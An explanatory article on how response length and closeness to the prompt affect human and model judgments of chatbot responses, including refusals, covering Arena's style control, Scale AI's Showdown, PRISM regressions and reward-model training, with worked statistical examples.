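# Response length, similarity to the prompt and the judging of refusals in language model comparisons

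## How a choice between two responses becomes a score and a training signal

Chatbots run on large language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce text a small piece at a time. Many requests to a chatbot have no single right answer, so developers and researchers often measure quality by comparing responses. In a pairwise comparison, a judge, who can be a person or another language model, sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one or declares a tie. Developers and researchers use collections of these judgments, called preference data, to rank models on public leaderboards and to train new ones.

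Longer responses tend to win these comparisons somewhat more often than shorter ones, and so do responses closer in meaning to the prompt. Both tendencies also appear when both responses refuse the user's request. A refusal may therefore win because it is better or only because it is longer. This matters to anyone who uses votes to judge how well a model refuses or to train a model.

### One request and two refusals

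Suppose a user types, "Write me a doctor's note so I can take tomorrow off work." One model responds, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." Another responds, "I can't write a note that claims to come from a doctor. Your employer would treat it as a medical record, and you could lose your job if anyone checked. I can help you write a short, honest email asking for the day off."

Researchers usually sort refusals by their reasons. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024), a study of refusals in training data and model outputs, separates cases where the model cannot do the task from cases where it should not. From here on, an ethical refusal is one made for reasons of safety, law or morality, and a technical refusal is one made because the model lacks the ability or the information. The long refusal above is ethical. If the user had asked a text-only chatbot to phone the doctor, the natural refusal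 would have been technical. However, *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) uses "refusal" only for the ethical kind, so refusal counts from two papers may not cover the same responses.

The short refusal gives no reason. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, call such a refusal bare and distinguish it from refusals that appeal to a lack of capacity, to the provider's policy, or to the harm or wrongness of the request. Bare refusals are harder to classify because, as here, a reader can tell only from the prompt that "can't" means "should not". Li and colleagues also record what accompanies the refusal, such as an apology or an alternative, and they separate alternatives that the response only offers from those it carries out. The long refusal offers to help with an email. Including the email would have made the response more useful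 to some users, but also longer.

A disclaimer is a warning or stated limitation in a response that still attempts the task. If a model wrote the note and added that only a doctor may sign it, the addition would be a disclaimer, not a refusal. Li and colleagues classify a response by what it provides, even if it also states a refusal, so an apology followed by the complete note counts as compliance.

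### Measuring length and closeness to the prompt

The short refusal has 8 words and 38 characters, counting spaces and punctuation. The long one has 45 words and 227 characters. Many studies instead count tokens, the whole words or fragments of words into which a model splits text. Token counts depend on the program that splits the text, called a tokenizer, so a fair comparison uses the same tokenizer for every response. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the voting website of that name, used the Llama 2 tokenizer for its dataset statistics.

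A difference of 20 tokens matters much more between two one-line replies than between two essays. *Does style matter?*, an analysis by LMSYS, the research organization that ran Chatbot Arena in its early years, therefore divides the difference in length by the sum of the two lengths. Responses of 500 and 520 tokens then differ by 0.02, and responses of 20 and 40 tokens by 0.33. By the same formula, the two refusals, at 8 and 45 words, differ by 0.70. Many refusals are short, so the choice of measure matters when comparing them.

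Researchers also express differences in standard deviation units. The standard deviation measures how far values typically lie from their average. Dividing by it puts different quantities, such as word counts and similarity scores, on a common scale. If length differences in a dataset have a standard deviation of 100 words, the 37-word difference between the two refusals is 0.37 standard deviations.

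Closeness in meaning needs a different instrument. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model assigns to a text, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two of these lists, u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds the products. Dividing by the bottom removes the effect of each list's magnitude, so only direction counts. The result is 1 for lists that point the same way, 0 for lists at right angles and −1 for lists that point in opposite directions. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If the embeddings are (4, 3) for the prompt, (3, 4) for a long refusal and (0, 1) for a short one, the long refusal's similarity to the prompt is 24/25, or 0.96. The short refusal's similarity is 3/5, or 0.60.

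That ordering is plausible for the real texts too. The long refusal mentions the note, the doctor and the day off, while the short refusal would fit almost any request. Length and prompt similarity can therefore increase together, so a researcher who analyzes only one of them may attribute the other's influence to it.

### From a vote to a leaderboard score

On Chatbot Arena, since renamed Arena, a visitor writes a prompt, reads responses from two unnamed models side by side and votes. So the person who wanted the doctor's note also judges the two refusals. Arena shows the models' names only after the vote, and according to its *FAQ*, votes cast with the names visible do not count towards the ranking.

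Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, describe the four buttons: one for each model, one for a tie and one for "both are bad". A voter can pick a winner just by comparing the responses, but pressing "both are bad" means judging them against some standard of what is acceptable. Someone who wanted the note and got two refusals could easily press it, even if they thought one refusal was more polite.

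The win rate of a response or a model is the share of its comparisons that it wins. In 100 votes on pairs like the one above, the long refusal might win 45 and the short refusal 35, with 20 ties. The long refusal's win rate is 45% if ties are counted and 56% (45 of 80) if they are left out. Win rates from two studies are therefore comparable only if the studies treated ties the same way.

Most leaderboards of this kind turn votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each competitor a score r and predicts

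P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ converts any number into a probability. Equal scores give each side a 50% chance of winning, a lead of 1 gives the leader a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Adding the same amount to every score changes no prediction, so Chiang and colleagues set one model's score to zero and measure the others relative to it. They choose the scores that make the recorded votes most probable.

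The basic formula does not allow for ties. A more fundamental limitation is that it uses a single number to represent every kind of quality. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists both limitations. LMArena, the company behind the site, also prepares the votes before fitting the formula. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025), it thins out very common prompts, removes conversations in which users try to make a model reveal its identity, and gives more weight to less common kinds of battles. If the vote on the doctor's note remains after these steps, it enters the calculation as one win for the model that wrote the long refusal, in the same way as a win on a mathematics question.

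Nothing in the formula refers to length. To see its influence, researchers add a term:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B + γ · d)

Here d is how much longer A is than B, in standard deviations, and γ is the weight on length, estimated from the votes. Suppose the responses are of equal quality, so that r_A and r_B cancel, and A is longer by one standard deviation. If γ is 0.25, close to what LMSYS estimated from Arena votes, then e^(−0.25) is about 0.78, and A's chance of being chosen is 1/1.78, or 56%. For two equally good refusals that differ in length by only 0.37 standard deviations, γ × d is about 0.09, and the longer one has a 52% chance.

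The same advantage matters less when one response is already much better. If A already leads by 2 on quality, an extra 0.25 raises its chance of being chosen from 88% to a little over 90%. Length is most likely to decide the outcome when the responses are otherwise close, as two refusals of the same request may well be.

### From preferences to a trained model

A leaderboard gives each model a score, but training requires a score for each response, including responses that no person has judged. Developers get these scores from a reward model, typically a language model modified to output a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y. The preference data used to train the reward model may come from paid annotators or from users. According to Arena's *How It Works* page, the site shares some user feedback with model developers.

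Each training example contains a prompt, the response that the judge chose and the response that the judge rejected. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that even when annotators rate how strongly they prefer a response, developers often reduce the rating to a plain choice before training. He also warns that "chosen" does not mean good, only better than the alternative. For example, a long refusal can be labeled "chosen" because the judge preferred it to a single curt sentence.

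The reward model uses the Bradley-Terry formula again, now with scores for responses in place of scores for models. Developers fit it by minimizing, on average over the data,

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected))

When the two responses have equal scores, the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response leads by 1, the loss falls to 0.31, and if it trails by 1, the loss rises to 1.31. Training changes the reward model's weights to lower the loss, which raises the scores of chosen responses relative to rejected ones. The pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly have the strongest effect on the weights.

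*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that training brings the predicted chances of winning into line with the win rates in the data. If 56 of 100 judges chose the long refusal and 44 chose the short one, the gap in scores that minimizes the loss is log(56/44), or about 0.24. This gap does not reveal the judges' reasons. It would be the same if every judge leaned slightly towards the long refusal, or if 56 of them always wanted an explanation and 44 always wanted brevity. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that pooling many people's choices does not recover a neutral "human preference", since the result depends on who voted and on how the method combines their choices.

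Most reward models receive only the text, though its length is easy enough to infer. The reward model in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) also takes the response's length, its toxicity, its similarity to the prompt and a marker for refusal as separate inputs, so that each can have its own weight.

In the last stage, the chatbot under training writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) sets out the goal, which in slightly simplified notation is to maximize the average of

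r(x, y) − λ · log(π(y|x) / π_start(y|x))

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the chatbot gives response y to prompt x, and π_start(y|x) is that probability before this stage began. The subtracted term penalizes movement away from the starting model, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

At the exact optimum of this formula, a reward gap of Δr between two responses multiplies the starting odds between them by e^(Δr/λ). Suppose the chatbot starts out equally likely to give the long and the short refusal, and the reward model scores the long one 0.25 higher. With λ at 1, the long refusal ends up with 56% of their combined probability, the same as its share of the votes. With λ at 0.1, it ends up with 92%. Training may not reach the optimum, but a mild preference among judges can in principle become a near-constant feature of a model's output.

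Some developers do not use a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization trains the chatbot directly on the chosen and rejected responses, using an implicit difference in reward instead of an explicit one. The chatbot can still learn a bias towards longer responses from this data.

### Length effect and length bias

If the long refusal wins 56% of the decided votes, the 6 points above 50% are a length effect, meaning the change in the chance of winning that goes with a longer response, whatever its cause. The long refusal also included an explanation and offered an email, which voters may have wanted. Length bias is the part of the length effect that remains when the added words add no value. We could test for it by comparing the short refusal with a padded one, such as "I'm sorry, but unfortunately this is something that I am really not able to help you with at this time." If the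 padded version won 51% of the decided votes, a small part of the 6 points would be bias and the rest would come from something else.

Writers often blur this distinction. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists "length bias" as a flaw of reward models and explains that a longer response is more likely to contain what the annotator wanted. Under the definitions above, that explanation describes a length effect with a good reason behind it. The weight γ in the voting formula is ambiguous in the same way, because it includes the effect of whatever tends to accompany length, including useful content.

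A confounder is a factor that influences both the feature under study and the outcome, and so distorts the apparent effect. Suppose stronger models write longer refusals and also explain themselves more clearly. Longer refusals would then win more often even if no voter cared about length. Which factor counts as the confounder depends on the question. LMSYS wanted to know how strong each model was, so its analysis treated length as a confounder, while a study of length has to account for strength. LMSYS also acknowledges that its regression omits some confounders, such as step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better.

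A mediator is a factor through which a cause has its effect. When a model explains its refusal, the explanation makes the response longer, so length is a mediator between the explanation and the vote. Analysts try to hold confounders constant, but holding a mediator constant can remove part of the effect they want to measure. A comparison limited to 45-word refusals would compare those that include an explanation with those that use the same number of words for something else, whereas developers usually choose between adding the explanation and leaving it out.

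## Longer responses in large collections of human votes

Longer responses do better on Chatbot Arena, on a rival site run by the data company Scale AI, and in PRISM, a research dataset of crowdworkers' ratings. None of these collections were designed to study refusals, so they show how length matters across prompts in general. The apparent size of the advantage depends on how the analysts measured length and what else they held constant.

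### Style control on Chatbot Arena

By August 2024, some people who followed the Arena ranking were puzzled that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked level with much larger models, and that Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many users' experience suggested. LMSYS suspected that voters were rewarding presentation as well as content, so it introduced "style control", a change to the ranking calculation that estimates the effects of the two separately.

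The method starts with counting. For both responses in each vote, LMSYS counted the tokens, headings, lists and passages in bold. It turned each count into a proportional difference, (A − B) / (A + B), the formula that gives 0.70 for the two refusals of the doctor's note. If A has three lists and B has one, the difference in lists is 2/4, or 0.5. LMSYS then put the four differences on a common scale and added them to the Bradley-Terry formula:

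P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B + γ₁ · length + γ₂ · lists + γ₃ · headings + γ₄ · bold)

The regression estimates the four weights and all the models' scores together. It can separate a model's strength from its wordiness because the same model sometimes writes more than its rival and sometimes less. If models tend to win more often when they write more, the weight on length rises, and models that usually write a lot get lower scores.

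Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. Against an equally strong model, a response that is one standard deviation longer has a 56% chance of winning, compared with just under 51% for one with one standard deviation more lists.

LMSYS also fitted versions with fewer terms. When it left out length, the weight on lists rose to 0.111, presumably because long responses usually contain more lists. When it left out the formatting terms, the weight on length rose only to 0.267. Much of the apparent preference for lists is therefore an effect of length, while formatting accounts for little of the length effect.

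These are modest weights for a single vote, but a model that writes in the same style every time gets the same small advantage in thousands of votes. Some models moved a long way in the overall ranking:

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
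| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Several models shared sixth place, so a small change in score could separate them by many ranks. A model's movement also depends on how much its style differs from its rivals' styles, so Claude 3 Opus could gain more from controlling for formatting than from controlling for length, even though length had the larger weight overall. On the prompts LMSYS classified as hard, Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th and GPT-4o-mini fell from 4th to 11th.

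LMSYS noted that analysts could add other features in the same way, including words common in refusals, but its published version did not include them. A curt refusal therefore counts only as a short response with little formatting, and if it loses, the loss slightly increases the weight on length.

### Arena's method since 2024

The models in that table are now more than two years old, but the weight on length barely changed in the following year. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, from April 2025, adds the number of emojis and the tone of each response. A Google model classified the tone on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. With these terms included, the weight on length was 0.238. Negative tone had the largest weight of any tone, at −0.043, and the weight on emojis was close to zero.

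In July 2025 LMArena released 140,000 conversations from the preceding three months. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes the style weights in the recent votes as "fairly stable" over time.

A weight estimated on ordinary chat may not suit other tasks. In August 2025, according to its changelog, LMArena made the plain Bradley-Terry formula the default again for ranking models that search the web, because style had different effects there.

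The approach has since become a general tool for removing unwanted influences from the ranking. LMArena has published its code, and *Arena-Rank* explains that an extension for "contextual features" produces the style-controlled leaderboards. In May 2026 the site began to count votes from ordinary chat sessions that it converted into comparisons. LMArena found that these voters favored the response on the left and models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns. It added a term to the formula for each tendency, as LMSYS had done for length.

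Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy page from April 2026, says that the changelog records every change of method since July 2025. The changelog gives no newer weight for response length, so the figure from April 2025 is the latest available. That figure may no longer be exact, because the votes that Arena added in May 2026 come disproportionately from longer and harder prompts, and the PRISM ratings suggest that response length matters more when the prompt is long.

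### Showdown's controls

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard inside a chat application. Users talk to a model of their choice, and the application occasionally invites them to compare that model's next response with another model's, with both names hidden. The left-hand response won 20% of comparisons when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other, and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer. Users could also declare a tie. If the side of the screen didn't affect the votes, about 13% of these comparisons were ties, and the longer response won 77% of the rest.

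Showdown's apparently much stronger effect can't be compared directly with Arena's 56%, because the two figures measure different things. Showdown's figure is for a very large gap of 2,000 tokens, and its raw win rates don't account for which model wrote the response. Google's Gemini models wrote the longest responses on average, and Gemini 2.5 Pro also led the ranking before any style control. Some of the wins for long responses were therefore wins for a popular model, which people may have preferred for reasons other than length.

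Scale AI's regression separates these influences much as Arena's does. It includes the differences in tokens, formatting elements and loading time, and a term for whether the user was already talking to the model. Controlling for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1st to 4th, Gemini 2.5 Flash from 5th to 10th and Claude Opus 4 from 6th to 3rd. Controlling for formatting alone moved OpenAI's o3, which often returned plain text, from 9th to 5th, but with all the controls together it was back in 9th.

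Surprisingly, users tended to prefer the response that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users may take a delay as a sign of more thorough thinking, but adds that some unmeasured factor could be responsible. Longer responses also tend to take longer to load, which makes it harder to tell whether length or loading time explains a preference.

For short refusals, the most important difference between Arena and Showdown is how they measure length. Arena uses the proportional difference, so refusals of 8 and 45 words are far apart. Showdown uses the difference in token count, so the same two refusals are about as close as two essays that differ by one sentence. When both responses are short, Showdown's control will correct too little if people react to proportions, and Arena's will correct too much if they react to the amount of text. Neither organization reports testing which measure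 works better for short responses.

### Ratings of several responses to the same prompt

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalyzes the PRISM dataset, whose creators recruited crowdworkers from many countries in late 2023. Each participant held up to seven conversations, which were on any subject, the participant's values or a controversial topic. In the first turn of each conversation, up to four models responded to the same prompt, and the participant rated each response from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 29,347 first-turn responses by 21 models to 1,396 participants. The median response had 57 words.

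Chen and colleagues compared each response only with the others in the same conversation. If one participant gives ratings of 80, 70 and 60 and a stricter one gives 50, 40 and 30, both sets become +10, 0 and −10 once the average of each set is subtracted. A strict rater or an unusual prompt therefore cannot produce a length effect by itself. The regression has the form

rating = conversation + model + screen position + (weights × features) + error

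The "model" term gives each of the 21 models its own general level, to allow for differences in strength. Each of the twelve features is scaled by how much it typically varies within a conversation. Chen and colleagues measured length as the logarithm of the word count, so an increase from 20 to 40 words counts the same as one from 200 to 400.

Of the twelve features, length had the largest weight and similarity to the prompt the second largest. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher (standard error 0.31), and the same increase in lists and headings with a rating 1.93 points higher (0.19). A participant's highest and lowest ratings in a conversation typically differed by 52 points, so the difference for length is about a tenth of that range. Including all twelve features raised the share of the variation in ratings that the regression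 explained from 19.5% to 25.6%, so most of the variation remained unexplained.

Each standard deviation increase in refusal language was associated with ratings 2.14 points lower (standard error 0.20). Chen and colleagues measured refusal language by counting stock phrases, such as "I am sorry, but" and "as an AI", and statements that the model has no personal opinions. An ethical refusal, a technical refusal and a full answer that opens with "As a language model" can all count as refusal language, while a refusal in less standard words may not, so the association is not exactly a penalty for refusing. Cautionary phrases, such as advice to consult a professional, had almost no association with ratings (0.05, standard error 0.16).

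The regression includes both length and refusal language, so the 2.14 points apply to responses of equal length. A refusal that is much shorter than the other responses would also lose points for its length.

#### Differences between conversations

The weight on length varied with the kind of conversation. It was 1.68 points higher when the topic was controversial and 0.96 points higher when the conversation was about the participant's values than in conversations on any subject. It also rose by 1.38 points for each standard deviation increase in prompt length. Chen and colleagues found no clear differences of this kind in the weights on lists and headings.

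The penalty for refusal language was 1.18 points smaller in conversations about controversial topics. Perhaps participants who asked about abortion or immigration were more willing to accept that a chatbot has no opinion to give, although the regression cannot confirm this. If the two differences hold more widely, a long, explanatory refusal would do relatively well on the subjects where models are likely to refuse. Chen and colleagues added this part of the analysis after writing their plan and label it exploratory.

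#### Two responses from the same model

The model terms adjust for differences in average strength, but a model may still be better at some prompts than at others. Later conversation turns allow a stricter check, because participants rated two responses from the same model. Longer responses still got higher ratings, by 1.84 points per standard deviation, and refusal language was still associated with lower ratings, by 0.81 points.

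Both weights are well under half their first-turn size, so part of the first-turn effect may have come from differences between models that the regression did not capture. But two responses from one model also tend to be similar, which gives a rater less to react to. The drop is therefore not a reliable estimate of how much of the first-turn effect was due to confounding.

#### People who ask for shorter answers

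Some people can want the opposite of what an average weight indicates. Participants could write open feedback after each conversation. Chen and colleagues searched this feedback with a set of rules and found at least one request for a shorter response from 7% of participants and at least one for a longer or more detailed response from 24%.

People who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight. For each participant, Chen and colleagues took the share of other conversations with a request for shorter responses and subtracted the share with a request for longer ones. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on this measure gave length 0.78 points less weight, roughly a seventh of the average weight. The result was similar (0.68 points) when the measure used only feedback from earlier conversations, so participants were not simply describing ratings they had just given.

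The rules for flagging requests for shorter responses are crude. An independent coder read a sample of the feedback and judged that about three quarters of the flagged requests were real, but that the rules had found only about a fifth of all such requests. Even so, people's written feedback agreed with their ratings, which is reassuring. A survey before the conversations asked participants how much they valued broad qualities such as creativity or safety. Their relative priorities among these qualities did not detectably predict how much weight they gave to length.

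Chen and colleagues also estimated how much the weight on length varies between people, putting the standard deviation at 0.17 around an average of 0.23. If the weights follow a bell curve, about one person in eleven prefers the shorter response when other things are equal. That figure depends heavily on the statistical model, since the researchers could not rule out that people do not differ at all when they used a method with fewer assumptions. Participants had about six conversations each, too few to identify reliably which of them preferred shorter responses.

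All the ratings date from late 2023, and a length cap cut off about one in eight responses mid-sentence. Some short responses may have received lower ratings because they were incomplete, although the regression includes a separate measure of such defects. The results also provide little evidence on whether people still favor extra length in responses of many hundreds of words. Arena and Showdown provide more recent evidence that length matters, but neither reports how its effect changes as responses get longer.

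### Why these regressions cannot separate detail from padding

Every analysis above measures length in tokens or words, so nine words of explanation in a refusal count the same as nine more words of apology. The weight on length therefore averages over both, in whatever proportion the models wrote them.

Suppose people vote on 100 pairs of responses from equally strong models, and one response in each pair is a standard deviation longer than the other. If voters simply like long text, the longer response might have a 56% chance of winning each pair. Voters who don't care about length could produce the same win rate. If the extra words add something useful in 24 of the pairs, and the longer response wins 18 of those and half of the other 76, it also wins 56 of the 100 votes. A regression would give length the same weight in both cases, about 0.24, even though voters are biased toward length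 only in the first.

A good measure of useful content would help to tell the cases apart, but one is hard to find. Chen and colleagues counted numbers and capitalized words per 100 words of text as a rough sign of factual content. This count had almost no association with how factual and informative participants said their preferred response was (0.01 on a standardized scale). The association with length was stronger (0.09). Participants saw longer responses as more informative, but nobody checked whether they were. The longer responses may have contained more facts, or participants may have assumed so because of the length.

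The length effect in PRISM may arise because a model's longer response to a given prompt is often its better one, because people favor length for its own sake, or from some of both. The regressions show that it cannot come from strict raters or from prompts that get high ratings whatever the response, and that it does not come only from strong models that write a lot.

LMSYS presented its style-controlled scores as a step towards separating style from substance. But if part of the weight on length reflects useful explanation, the adjustment removes credit that a model has earned. A model that explains each refusal would lose points for the words in the explanation, just as it would for padding. LMSYS planned randomized trials of length and formatting to deal with such problems, but in April 2025 LMArena still described its analysis as observational.

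## Responses close in wording and meaning to the prompt

Similarity to the prompt came second to length in the PRISM ratings, but a similarity score is harder to interpret than a word count. A response can score high because it stays on topic, names what the user asked for, or merely repeats the question.

### Three refusals of equal length

Here are three more refusals of the request "Write me a doctor's note so I can take tomorrow off work." Each has eight words, so length cannot explain any difference between them. The simplest way to compare them with the prompt is to represent each text as a list with one entry for every possible word, 1 if the word occurs and 0 if it does not. The prompt has twelve different words and each refusal has eight, so the cosine similarity is the number of shared words divided by √(12 × 8).

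| Refusal | Words shared with the prompt | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." | I | 0.10 |
| "I can't forge a doctor's note for you." | I, a, doctor's, note | 0.41 |
| "Write you a doctor's note for tomorrow? No." | write, a, doctor's, note, tomorrow | 0.51 |

The first refusal is on topic, since the user knows what "that" means, but it scores low because it names nothing in the request. The second refusal names the note, and the word "forge" hints at the reason for refusing. The third has the highest score but tells the user only "no". Voters who prefer the second refusal to the first may be rewarding useful information, while those who prefer the third to the second would be rewarding it for repeating the prompt, but both groups choose the response closer to the prompt.

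Counting shared words also misses responses that answer the prompt in different words. "To whom it may concern: my patient is unfit for duty until Thursday" shares no words with the prompt, though it is exactly what the user asked for. An embedding should do better because it reflects meaning as well as wording. It would probably still rank the three refusals similarly, but with different scores.

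Even a good embedding compares what two texts are about, not whether one fulfills the other. An offer to forge a doctor's note and a refusal to forge one are about the same thing, so they are likely to get similar scores.

### How the embedding model handles long text

Chen and colleagues used all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small, free embedding model, as did Oprea and Bâra. According to *Pretrained Models*, a documentation page from Sentence Transformers, which distributes the model, the training data for this family of models contained more than a billion pairs of texts. The contrastive training objective rewarded the model for giving matching texts a higher cosine similarity than mismatched ones. Sentence Transformers' description of the model, *all MiniLM L6 v2*, recommends it for sentences and short paragraphs.

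By default, the software cuts off text after 256 tokens. Sentence Transformers' *Computing Embeddings* equates 512 tokens with about 300 to 400 English words, so 256 tokens are roughly 150 to 200 words. Text after that point does not affect a response's similarity score.

The limit also depends on how a researcher loads the model. In *Model Card describes input size as 256 but Tokenizer is using 512*, a user called luciancap001 asked why the two numbers differed. Tom Aarsen of Sentence Transformers replied that the training texts were shorter than 256 tokens and that the model performed worse on longer inputs than on the same inputs cut to 256. The project's own software applies the 256-token limit, but a more general library that can also run the model does not. Two studies can therefore use the same embedding model but measure different amounts of each response.

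This cutoff can make measured similarity depend on response length. Suppose a 600-word response begins by restating the request and then moves on to background and side issues. The embedding covers only the first third, so the response looks closer to the prompt than the full text is. If the response begins with general background and gets to the request later, the cutoff makes it look further away. The direction of the error depends on how a model's long responses usually begin, so it can differ between models.

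Each word has more effect on the embedding of a short response, because the model computes a list of numbers for each token and averages these lists into one. A single mention of the doctor's note therefore changes the embedding of an eight-word refusal far more than that of a 150-word one. But a longer refusal has more room to name details of the request. Whether it ends up more similar to the prompt depends on what the additional words are about. Oprea and Bâra found a weak positive relationship between length and similarity in their data, with a lot of scatter, especially among short responses.

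Most refusals fit easily within 256 tokens, but long prompts may not. If a user pastes in a long document and puts the request at the end, the software can cut off the request, and the similarity score then measures how close the refusal is to the document.

### The similarity coefficient in PRISM

Chen and colleagues compared the embeddings of each first-turn response and the prompt it answered. Within a conversation, responses that were one standard deviation closer to the prompt received ratings 3.69 points higher (standard error 0.19). That is about two thirds of the weight on length, and about 7% of the typical gap between a participant's highest and lowest ratings. The regression included length, so the result does not simply reflect longer responses having more room to mention the topic. The cutoff should not matter much, because half the responses had 57 words or fewer.

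The analysis also included a score for how similar the response was to the participant's description of themselves. Its weight was only 0.83 points, so participants were not just giving higher ratings to responses that resembled anything they had written.

When two responses came from the same model in later turns, the weight on prompt similarity fell to 1.12 points, about the same proportional drop as for length. The weight on prompt similarity was also 1.43 points lower in conversations about controversial topics than in unguided ones, whereas the weight on length was higher.

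Chen and colleagues call the measure "relevance to prompt" and intended it to represent how helpful and relevant a response was, but it was a poor stand-in for what participants perceived. After each conversation, participants rated how helpful their chosen response was. Those ratings had almost no association with how much closer the response was to the prompt than the alternatives were (0.01 on a standardized scale), and an association of 0.07 with the response's own similarity score. The ratings covered only chosen responses and were mostly high, which left little variation to explain. Even so, the 3.69 points should not be read as the value of being relevant.

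Part of the coefficient on similarity may also reflect participants' dislike of refusals. A vague refusal that contained none of the counted stock phrases would still have low similarity to the prompt. If participants marked it down for not answering, the coefficient would increase.

### Preferred responses in PRISM and UltraFeedback

In *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, Bian, Han and colleagues (2025) looked at prompt similarity as part of a study of group chats in which language models played characters. They found that consecutive messages in these chats were more alike in meaning than in human conversations. To see whether training data could be responsible, they examined PRISM, a dataset of responses rated by people, and UltraFeedback, whose responses were rated by a language model.

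A response counted as preferred if its rating was above the middle of the scale (50 in PRISM, 5 in UltraFeedback) and dispreferred if it was below. In both datasets, preferred responses were closer to their prompts on average (p < 0.001), and the gap was larger in PRISM. However, the results show the averages only in a bar chart and do not give the size of either gap.

The p-value is a poor guide to the size of the gap because the samples are so large. Bian and colleagues report 97,108 preferred and 39,634 dispreferred responses for PRISM. If these were all independent, a gap of 0.02 standard deviations would give p < 0.001. With a gap that small, a randomly picked preferred response would be closer to its prompt than a randomly picked dispreferred one about 50.6% of the time. For UltraFeedback, which has more than half a million responses by their count, a gap of 0.01 standard deviations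 would be enough. Responses to the same prompt are not independent, so the true thresholds are somewhat higher, but a highly significant gap could still be too small to matter in any single comparison.

Splitting ratings at the midpoint also differs from comparing responses in pairs. If a participant rates three responses 90, 70 and 60, all three count as preferred, although two were rated below the first. If a stricter participant rates them 45, 40 and 30, even the highest-rated response counts as dispreferred. About 71% of the PRISM responses and 76% of the UltraFeedback responses fell in the preferred group, so that group must include many responses that were rated below an alternative.

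Pooling the responses in this way mixes differences between responses with differences between prompts. For example, specific factual questions may tend to get both closer responses and higher ratings than casual remarks do. Preferred responses would then be closer to their prompts on average even if similarity did not affect which response a person liked best. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem for PRISM by comparing responses within the same conversation, but no such check is available here for UltraFeedback.

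Bian and colleagues suggest that training on these datasets may encourage responses that are more "on-topic and semantically redundant". Being on-topic is very different from being redundant, as the refusals that forge a note and echo the question show, and an average similarity score does not reveal which quality the raters rewarded. Bian and colleagues describe the mechanisms behind their findings as correlational.

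### A weak signal that improved a reward model

HH-RLHF is a collection of paired dialogues from the AI company Anthropic, in which each pair has a chosen and a rejected version. Oprea and Bâra found almost no difference in prompt similarity between the two groups. Both peaked at around 0.75 to 0.85, and their box plots looked nearly identical. Yet similarity was the second most useful of the four features they added to their reward model:

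| Input to the reward model | ROC-AUC | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.74 | 72% |
| Text and refusal marker | 0.76 | 74% |
| Text and length | 0.77 | 75% |
| Text and prompt similarity | 0.79 | 77% |
| Text and toxicity score | 0.80 | 78% |
| Text and all four features | 0.84 | 83% |

ROC-AUC is the probability that a random chosen response scores higher than a random rejected one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

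These two findings can both be true if, for example, the chosen response is consistently a little closer to the prompt but similarity varies much more from prompt to prompt. Suppose the chosen and rejected responses have similarity scores of 0.50 and 0.48 for one prompt, 0.70 and 0.68 for another, and 0.90 and 0.88 for a third. Plots of the two groups would look almost the same, even though the chosen response is closer to the prompt in all three cases.

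Oprea and Bâra favor the other possibility, that a feature weak by itself can be useful in combination with others. For example, in a set of 100 harmless and 100 harmful requests, the response closer to the prompt might win 70 of the harmless comparisons because it sticks to the question, but lose 70 of the harmful ones because it goes along with what the user wants. It would then win 100 of the 200 comparisons, so similarity alone would predict nothing. A reward model that also takes the text as input and can detect harmful requests could use similarity to get 140 right. Oprea and Bâra's reward model has terms that allow the effect of similarity to depend on the text.

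There may also be a more mundane explanation, since the length analysis seems to have measured entire dialogues rather than final replies. Its "responses" average 956 characters for chosen and 940 for rejected, and both groups have the same maximum of 10,991. The dataset stores each side as a whole dialogue, and the final replies in the printed examples are much shorter, at a few hundred characters or less. The refusal count, which was an implausible 72–73% in both groups, was perhaps also based on entire dialogues.

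If the similarity plots did the same, each "response" contained the prompt it was compared with, which would make similarity high for both groups and nearly equal within each pair. In long dialogues, the 256-token cutoff would also remove the final reply, the only part that differs between a chosen dialogue and its rejected counterpart. The average dialogue, at about 170 words, is already close to that limit.

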